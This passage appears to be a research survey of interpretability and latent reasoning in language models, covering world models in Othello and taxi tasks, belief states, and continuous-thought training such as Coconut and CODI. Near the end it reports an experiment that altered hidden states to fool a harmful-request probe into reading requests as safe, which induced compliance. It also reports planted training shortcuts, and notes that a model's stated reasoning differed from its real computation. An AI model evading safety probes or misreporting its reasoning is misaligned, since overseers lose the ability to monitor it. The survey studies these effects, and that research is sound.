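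McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code and turning sentences into the passive. They then replaced the model's hidden states with those computed from the equation, in every layer and at every input token that varied between questions. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task. The best roles described each word's function in the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and outperformed roles based only on word order.

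The researchers tested seven language models differently, using the hidden state at the full stop of a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this state. When they gave it the state computed from the equation instead, it still reconstructed every simple sentence like "The spy helped the poet". For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word position fitted better than grammatical roles, so the structure at the full stop is less abstract than the one in a linguist's diagram.

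The equation also allows precise edits to the hidden states. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the economists were polite. Such edits to adjectives worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90%. Changing which word filled a role usually worked even if the researchers edited only the state at that word's position. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless they also edited the states at later tokens.

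This is very good evidence that GPT-OSS represents which word is where and uses that information, but weaker evidence about intermediate results. The equation adds one term for each input token, and such a sum cannot generally represent a product such as 3 × −4. GPT-OSS presumably did the multiplication at later positions, where the researchers had not replaced its hidden states. The researchers also supplied the roles themselves and acknowledge that a good fit does not establish exactly which roles the model uses.

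### Hidden states during written reasoning

The models discussed so far mostly answered immediately. Reasoning models have had extra training, through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought first. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied one of these, QwQ-32B, on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. A disguised version keeps the same rules but replaces the normal terms with unrelated words, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves". QwQ solved 96% of the normal puzzles and 35% of the disguised ones. Its chain of thought averaged about 3,600 tokens on the normal puzzles and 16,200 on the disguised ones.

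The researchers made 15 sets of disguised names. Every 200 tokens, they averaged the recent hidden states at each action's name and subtracted the average over all actions. As QwQ wrote, its states for "attack" became more like its states for the same action under other names. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model stopped examining single actions and started combining them. QwQ's base model, which had no reasoning training, showed almost the same change when it read QwQ's text. Apparently, ordinary training had already produced the ability to adapt, and reasoning training taught the model to write text that uses it.

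To test whether the refined states help, the researchers took them from late in successful runs and mixed them into early parts of new ones, at tokens 1,500 to 2,500. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%, but the average gain was only a few points. In early layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meaning of words like "attack". From about layer 20, the refined states did better than random ones, and states averaged over many sets of names did best. In the layers where subtraction worked best, subtracting the refined states lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones.

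The effects are in the expected direction but small. QwQ also kept reasonable accuracy when the same vector replaced the states for every action over a stretch of 2,000 tokens, so it can't depend very heavily on those states at any one time.

This suggests that written reasoning may do more than record what the hidden states could work out alone. Each time QwQ writes "attack", the word starts from the same embedding, so the model has to get its new meaning by attending to earlier text. Words that look like filler may help build that meaning. But the gains from steering suggest that a good vector can replace a little of the writing.

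On easier problems, models can work out the answer in their hidden states before writing it, as in the multilingual study, where they solved some grade-school maths problems before writing any steps. In the experiments that copied states from a written chain of thought into another run, early states could also produce the right answer, but that does not show that the original run had finished reasoning. On harder problems, models still seem to rely on the written steps for much of their reasoning.

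A model's account of its reasoning can also differ from its actual computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in its circuit estimated a sum near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after answering, so the example is weak evidence about steps that a model writes before answering and then relies on.

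### How much the circuits cover

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The error terms have no interpretation. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it also can't explain why a head attends where it does. In one published example, Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in three languages. The features for "opposite" acted partly by changing where attention went, which the graph could not show. The variables in ABA patterns depend on the same kind of change in attention, so a circuit graph could miss much of that mechanism.

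This matters less for the second premise, that models compute intermediate results and use them, because a few well-tested examples are enough to show that this happens. The interventions on rabbits and Texas changed the real model, so they do not depend on the replacement model being accurate everywhere. But an argument for changing how models are trained also depends on how often this happens, and hand-picked prompts are very poor evidence of that. The studies that test many prompts avoid some of this selection, but they use short, artificial tasks.

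One result connects a hand-picked circuit to ordinary text. A feature that Haiku used to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of academic references. In one reference, the model used it to work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

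## Models trained on worlds whose true state is known

Researchers studying models trained on ordinary text have to guess which concepts to look for, because nobody can list everything a perfect model would represent. In a board game, the rules determine where every piece is after any sequence of moves, so an experimenter can compare a model's hidden states with the whole board. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison for a taxi on a known street map or a planet in a simulated orbit. They usually train a small transformer from scratch on such a world, so they also know that the training data contained no description of that world.

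### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The training data did not include the board or the rules.

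The researchers then trained probes on the model's hidden states to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but small neural networks identified the contents of the squares accurately. When the researchers edited the hidden states to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

The need for nonlinear probes weakened the evidence, because a powerful probe might work out part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the earlier linear probes had failed because they labelled discs by colour. OthelloGPT represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction can mean "black". With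 the new labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer, and moving the state along a probe's direction was enough to change the predicted moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also reports evidence of a board representation in seven kinds of language model trained on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5.

A transformer can't easily update the board after every move, as a person would. OthelloGPT mostly finishes its representation of the board around the fifth of its eight layers. At the next move, only later layers can use that representation, which is too late for it to be the starting point for working out the new board.

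Researchers who studied OthelloGPT's internals in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the state of the board by combining many local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only to those squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs another rule. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since automated the search for such neurons.

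The evidence that OthelloGPT represents the board and uses it still holds, but the local rules suggest that a model can have an accurate internal state without having learned the simple, general rule that produces it.

### Computing a belief state

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. More often, the past leaves some uncertainty, and an ideal predictor has to keep track of probabilities. A belief state is a summary of the past that holds everything in it that is useful for predicting the future. Following Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a summary $b_t$ of the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$ is a belief state if

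$$P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_T \mid b_t) = P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

Someone who knows only $b_t$ can therefore predict the whole future as well as someone who has the full history.

Take a machine that is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer starts at even odds and sees a 1. By Bayes' rule,

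$$P(A \mid 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

The machine may then switch, so the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next symbol is therefore 1 with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

If the next symbol is 0, the same calculation lowers the probability of A to 0.43. If the 0 had come before the 1, the probability would be 0.57, so it depends on the order of the symbols as well as the number of ones. Once this probability is known, nothing else about the past would improve any prediction.

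For any number of hidden states, one formula covers both steps:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$. In the example,

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.02&0.18\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.37, 0.13). Dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26).

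### Belief states in the residual stream

If a process has three hidden states, a belief about which one it is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) chose a three-state process whose possible beliefs form a fractal within the triangle. They trained a small transformer to predict the process's tokens, then fitted a linear regression from the final layer's 64 numbers to the correct beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal and also worked on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre.

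The model had learned to track hidden states it was never given, but the fractal is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because different beliefs in this process also give different next-token probabilities, arranged in much the same way. A model that kept only those probabilities could produce a similar picture. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the model used the beliefs.

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, which poses the same difficulty for a transformer as updating the Othello board. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention gets around it by adding up a separate contribution from each earlier token. In the two-state example, a 1 raises the probability of A by 0.24, and this effect shrinks by a fifth with each further symbol. The table compares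 the sum with the correct belief:

| Symbols seen | Sum of separate contributions | Correct probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1, 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.09 | 0.86 |

The last sum is not a valid probability. In the one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, the states after attention had the geometry expected from such sums. The states after the MLP had the correct geometry, so the MLP apparently makes the correction.

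A belief state covering five processes, each needing two numbers, takes ten numbers if the model tracks the processes separately and 242 if it tracks every combination. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five such processes into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing to indicate that a token had parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the hidden states, and each process had its own nearly separate set of directions.

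The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the separate representation lose useful information, but the models still started with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training. Next-token prediction thus seems to bias models toward representing a world's parts separately, at least when the world is built from parts.

### The taxi test

A model can do well on both next-token accuracy and probes without having the structure of its world right. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four. If the board has 1,000 rows and a move is legal whenever its column is not full, a player who knows nothing about the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

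One study trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The study introduced two tests. Compression measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Distinction measures whether it finds the continuations that are legal in one situation but not in another.

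| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate, so the model's errors were not just occasional random slips. Replacing 10% of the shortest-route model's choices with random legal turns cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 8%. The random-walk model's share was still 74% when three-quarters of its choices were replaced.

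They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's hidden states and reached a different conclusion. They gave each intersection a direction, its average hidden state minus the overall average. These directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. They then subtracted the direction for the taxi's real location and added the one for a different intersection next to the destination. In a test on 200 scenes, the model chose the correct move from the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. Separate probes predicted which intersection a move leads to with 89% accuracy, so the model represents the streets too.

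The model can have a good map and still produce bad routes because its representations of different intersections overlap. The directions that represent about 4,500 intersections in its hidden states lie mostly within 244 dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis would predict this overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the model can mistake that intersection for another. This happens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of training positions meet both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the test used to draw the map.

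The compression scores have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at an intersection. The model located both routes correctly in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. Its mistakes came later, on long and unusual continuations. Strengthening the model's representation of the correct location after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so losing track of the location explains at least part of the failure.

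This is good evidence that the random-walk model has a map and uses it, and that a map reconstructed from a model's outputs can be misleading. It does not show that the other two models have accurate maps, since the same method could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in them. Changing the training objective made much less difference than changing the routes. Other researchers have also compared training objectives on this task.

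### Kepler, Newton and the orbit test

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The search found the correct law for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

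The comparison seems a little unfair because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. A model given only positions may therefore be unable to infer the strength of the force, however well it has learned the law of gravity. But the model also did poorly on a broader test, in which the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

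Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Othello. They assigned each board a random label, fine-tuned models on a few examples, and checked whether two games that reached the same board got the same prediction. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. This is surprising because OthelloGPT's board representation affects its moves, but a model may not rely on the same representation when it learns another task. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the board, the wrong boards often had the same legal moves as the right one. The taxi model also represents intersections with the same legal turns as similar directions in its hidden states, so when it confuses two intersections, the turn it chooses is often still legal.

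In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the orbit model's failure to the way its coordinates were tokenized. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so neighbouring positions started with unrelated embeddings. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead trained models on exact coordinates, using a simpler set of orbits, and added noise to past positions so that the models learned to tolerate errors in their own predictions.

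These models represented orbits differently depending on how many past positions they were given. In the model given 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force on the planet with an R² of about 0.9. In the model given two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The first model's representation resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second's resembles Newton's description in terms of force. This evidence comes only from probes, so it doesn't show that either model uses these quantities.

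The Kepler-like model also predicted more accurately. An ellipse, together with the planet's position and direction of travel, determines the rest of the orbit just as position and velocity do, so either description could serve as a belief state. The definition specifies what information a state must contain but not its form, so a model can have an excellent belief state without representing the law a physicist would want.

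### Why next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state

The orbit models learned different things because one could look back much further than the other. The ability to look back also explains why a perfect next-token predictor may not have a belief state in its final hidden state. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that perfect predictors without one exist for some kinds of sequence.

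A simple case is a sequence in groups of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the model knows where each group starts and has just read the first bit:

1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. The model can therefore have the same final hidden state in both cases and still predict perfectly.
2. That state is not a belief state, because the first bit affects how the next two bits are related.
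3. After the second bit, the model needs the first one again. Attention can fetch it from an earlier layer at the first bit's position, where the token's embedding is still available.

A recurrent network could not discard the first bit, because it has to carry its entire memory forward in one state. Teoh and colleagues argue that attention removes the pressure to compress the past into a summary, and they propose an additional training target to restore that pressure.

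*The Belief State Transformer* proves a similar result for models that predict several future tokens at once. In the three-bit example, the second and third bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 after the first bit, so storing the first still doesn't help a model that predicts the other two separately.

The theorem establishes only what can happen, not what training usually produces. In a 2024 study, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this three-bit process without marking where the groups began. A linear map recovered the belief states well from the joined states of all layers at a position, but not from any single layer, including the final one. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. So the model kept information about the more distant future,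 but spread it across layers.

This gives some support to the fourth premise, that next-token prediction leaves internal states weaker than they could be. The support is limited because information missing from one vector may still be available to the model through attention. Testing whether a compact state would improve the model's behaviour requires training a model to form one.

### From small worlds to large language models

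The processes in the 2024 study had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of beliefs about natural language would not fit in a residual stream, so a large model would have to compress them. Their later result suggests that a model could do this by tracking separate parts of the world in separate directions. But the worlds they built for that study had parts that were independent or nearly so, and the hidden causes of real text may depend on each other much more.

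*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) maps how pretrained language models represent their beliefs about streams of numbers, but does not extend the method to ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden state to generated prose. A Gemma model wrote the text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, with a 5% chance at each token of moving to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text.

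A linear probe on the new model identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with access to the steered Gemma model and 12.5% for guessing. The probe's R² for the full set of probabilities was 0.49. But a control model, trained on text in which the steering could jump to any of the other seven directions, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from detecting the effects of steering, and only a small part from having learned how the hidden state moves.

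In an existing large model, nobody knows the correct beliefs in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of dictionary entries whose combined activity formed a triangle or a similar shape, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, a state's position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single entry did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three random groups passed this test. Only one of the five also had a positive score when Levinson steered the model, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is too weak to show that Gemma tracks beliefs in this way.

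In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues each set allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21. Given the reanalysis of the taxi model, this low score is weak evidence that GPT-4 lacks an internal picture of the seats, but better evidence that it does not use one reliably.

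The choice of training data may be the biggest obstacle to generalising from small worlds. The taxi model that learned a good map was trained on random walks, while those trained on efficient routes did not learn one. Likewise, in the 2024 tests, an Othello model trained on randomly generated games did well on compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games did poorly on both. Random games include strange positions that good players avoid, so a model has to learn more of the rules to predict the moves. Ordinary text is more like championship games than random ones because people write with a purpose, but it is also far more varied than either.

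## Training models to keep reasoning steps in hidden states

If hidden states can hold intermediate results, a model might not need to write those results down. The first methods based on this idea train a model to reason silently and write only the answer. They test the third premise, that putting hidden states into words has drawbacks. Writing takes time because the model has to run once for every token, and it may reduce accuracy if it forces the model to commit to one step too early.

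### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 to multiply five-digit numbers without writing the working. Their method uses three networks and has three stages:

1. A teacher learns to write the steps and then the answer. A student receives the question and some of the teacher's hidden states from those steps, and learns to give the answer.
2. An emulator learns to predict the same hidden states from the question alone.
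3. The researchers connect the emulator to the student and train both to produce the right answer. They no longer need the teacher.

A teacher with $L$ layers has $L$ hidden states for every token of its working. The researchers keep only one vector per layer and move to later tokens as they go up, so the last vector comes from the top layer near the end of the working. In a test on four-digit multiplication, this choice gave 100% accuracy, while taking every vector from the first token gave 29.9%. The emulator then minimises

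$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert z_l-\hat z_l\rVert^2,$$

where $z_l$ is the teacher's vector from layer $l$ and $\hat z_l$ is the prediction. This is a latent objective, because its target is a hidden state.

Squared error works badly when several chains of reasoning are equally good. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the two hidden states, which matches neither. For word problems, the emulator therefore makes a separate prediction for each token the teacher might write at that point. This raised the smallest GPT-2's accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%.

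The next size up, GPT-2 Medium, got these results:

| Training | Five-digit multiplication | Word problems | Relative speed on multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2% | 17% | 1.00 |
| Teacher's hidden states | 96% | 22% | 0.73 |
| Written steps | 100% | 44% | 0.14 |

The smallest GPT-2, which has half as many layers, scored 97% on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit multiplication. The number of layers probably limits how many steps a model can carry out in its hidden states.

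These results show what a training method can do, but they are weak evidence about ordinary models. If anything, the 2% in the first row suggests that fine-tuning on answers did not teach GPT-2 Medium to multiply in its hidden states, even though it had enough layers for the computation. Deng and colleagues mention a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 89.9% after training on 50 million examples, compared with their 808,000. That fits the fourth premise, that ordinary training takes more data than necessary to produce intermediate results. But the student also benefited from written steps that the answers-only model never saw.

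Those steps may matter more than the hidden-state target. On word problems, the third stage, which trains only on answers, raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 9.4% to 21.9%. Accuracy reached only 13.0% when the emulator was still trained to predict the teacher's states. A 2024 method by some of the same researchers drops the target. It deletes the written steps a few tokens at a time during training until only the answer is left, and it reached 30% accuracy on the same word problems.

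### Continuous thoughts

Normally, a model's next input is the embedding of the token it has just written. In Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, Hao and colleagues skip the writing. Between two special markers, the next input is the hidden state itself:

$$\text{input}_{t+1}=\begin{cases}e(x_{t+1}) & \text{when the model writes}\\ h_t & \text{when it reasons silently,}\end{cases}$$

where $e(x_{t+1})$ is the embedding of the written token and $h_t$ is the final-layer hidden state at the previous position. Each $h_t$ that the model reads back in this way is a continuous thought.

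Each continuous thought passes through every layer again, so six of them give a 12-layer model up to 72 more layers of sequential computation. Filler tokens do not add sequential layers.

To teach a model to use the loop, the researchers start with written steps and replace them in stages. Suppose a shop sells 3 boxes of 4 pens and 5 loose pens, at $2 per pen. With two thoughts for each step, the training text changes like this:

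| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17, 17 × 2 = 34, answer 34 |
| 1 | two thoughts, 12 + 5 = 17, 17 × 2 = 34, answer 34 |
| 2 | four thoughts, 17 × 2 = 34, answer 34 |
| 3 | six thoughts, answer 34 |

Coconut computes its loss only on the remaining text, not on the latent thoughts, so nothing requires a thought to resemble the step it replaced. Training is slow because each thought depends on the one before it and the model has to run again for each.

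Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles. They also tried versions that left out one ingredient:

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with pause tokens for thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
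| Same stages, with nothing for thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Thoughts without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut's strongest result is on ProsQA, where it beat written steps by almost 20 points and used 14 tokens instead of 49. The gain comes mostly from the staged training, since a model that went through the same stages without hidden-state thoughts did nearly as well. On maths, the thoughts seem to help, adding ten points over pause tokens, which take up the same positions but don't feed hidden states back into the model. The model with written steps was still clearly better on maths.

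In the last row, GPT-2 without written steps to start from did no better than a model that answers immediately. This suggests that removing the written steps is not enough to make a model reason in its hidden states.

### Several steps in one vector

Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can do a breadth-first search, exploring these steps in parallel before choosing one. In ProsQA, a model reads statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and must find a chain of them that leads from a named individual to a category.

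To see which steps the model was considering, the researchers interrupted it after each thought and made it continue in words. In one puzzle about Alex, the most likely next category after one thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which can be reached only through a different first step, "grimpus", so it had not settled on "lempus" after the first thought. Across the test set, probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

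Spread-out probabilities could also just mean that the model is unsure. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on a model trained through Coconut's stages with pause tokens and no feedback loop, and found the same pattern. Another model kept the loop but sometimes trained on examples from other stages, and the probability it gave the right paths fell with depth instead of rising. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule and is not good evidence that the loop carries out a search.

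### Later methods and recurrent depth

Researchers have since proposed many other methods, although they still often study and build on Coconut. Among the newer ones, the best studied is CODI, from 2025, in which one model learns to solve problems both with written steps and with continuous thoughts. An extra loss pulls the hidden state at a key token in the silent version towards its counterpart in the written version. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, retrained both methods and got these GSM8K scores:

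| Model | Answers only | Coconut | CODI | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16.8% | 33.1% | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 35.7% | 56.0% | 59.4% |

CODI scores almost as well as reasoning in written steps, with fewer than half as many tokens. The Coconut score for Llama may be too low, since the CODI paper had reported 45.3% for it.

Other successors change the thoughts fed back into the model. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that must reconstruct each written step from the matching thought, which gives every thought its own training signal. "Soft thinking" methods feed back a weighted mixture of word embeddings. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) reports that Coconut's thoughts collapse, becoming nearly identical for different inputs after two steps. The paper's method avoids this in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Ignoring the thoughts when answering lowered these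 models' accuracy by 9.1% and 6.5%, respectively. Badly made thoughts can also lower accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter version without the method's final training stage scored 45.3%, compared with 61.6% for one that used pause tokens throughout.

Another way to add computation is recurrent depth, which repeats the same layers without adding positions to the model's input. Some people suspect that GPT-6 Astra uses this design. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) combines looping with continuous thoughts. It refines a fixed set of thoughts together over several loops, which takes less time than producing them one by one. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) also refines all its thoughts at once.

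This research is still fairly early. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only about ten continuous thoughts, although some now also handle images. By comparison, QwQ-32B wrote thousands of tokens on a single block puzzle. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) argues that a model can reason just as efficiently with a short chain of discrete tokens instead of continuous vectors.

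### Do the thoughts do the reasoning?

A model with continuous thoughts could score well without using them, because the same training also changes its weights. The simplest test is to remove the thoughts when the model answers. Aswal and colleagues did this with GPT-2:

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
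| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The thoughts are unnecessary for the logic puzzles and seem important for maths, though less important than the maths figures suggest. Without its thoughts, Coconut did worse on maths than a model trained only on answers, so some of the drop must come from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. The version trained on mixed stages improved without thoughts, from 30.8% to 39.1%, perhaps because it went back to writing out its steps.

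Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this problem by training each model so that it could answer immediately, write out its steps or use continuous thoughts. When all three modes had the same training, continuous thoughts had almost no advantage over immediate answers on the logic puzzles. Written steps were still better than continuous thoughts on maths.

### Steering, swapping and shortcuts

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the hidden states of a model's reasoning steps changes its answer. They fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, using either written steps or five continuous thoughts. They then used a probe for harmful requests to find the smallest change to a hidden state that would make a request look safe to the probe. Changing the states of written steps made the models comply in 12% to 58% of cases, depending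 on the model, while changing continuous thoughts did so in at most 10%.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the reasoning between different questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Swapping written steps changed 53–75% of answers and lowered accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%. Swapping continuous thoughts changed 8–23% of answers and moved accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. They conclude that the continuous thoughts are placeholders.

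That conclusion is too broad. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts on ProntoQA, which barely requires them, and knowledge questions may not need many intermediate steps either. If these thoughts had also collapsed to nearly the same vector, as *Latent Thoughts Tuning* reports for Coconut, swapping them would change little. The results are still good evidence that a model can produce continuous thoughts that its answers mostly don't depend on.

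In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data of Llama 3 8B. When option C was correct in about 75% of the training questions, the model chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, compared with about 30% after normal training. They also trained the model with a passage about the correct answer before each question. It then scored nearly 100% on new questions with such a passage, 13% on questions without one, and almost 0% when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored a little over 60% in all three cases.

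This shows that Coconut does not prevent shortcuts, but it is weak evidence that Coconut causes them, because the researchers did not train a comparison model with written steps on the same data. Errors caused by the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, when the model still wrote its steps, to nearly 100% after the second. But by then the model had also received twice as much training on data containing the shortcut.

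### Intervening on one step at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how much each of six latent thoughts affected a model's answer. In Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3 4B, they set one thought to zero, let the model continue and counted how often the answer changed. On maths, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers, or more. On commonsense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. Zeroing a middle thought often changed the most answers, and stronger models changed fewer answers overall.

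They also stopped the reasoning early. On commonsense questions, nearly all the correct answers a model could reach were available after the first few thoughts, while on maths new correct answers kept appearing up to the sixth. More thoughts therefore seem to help with arithmetic, though they do not all have the same function.

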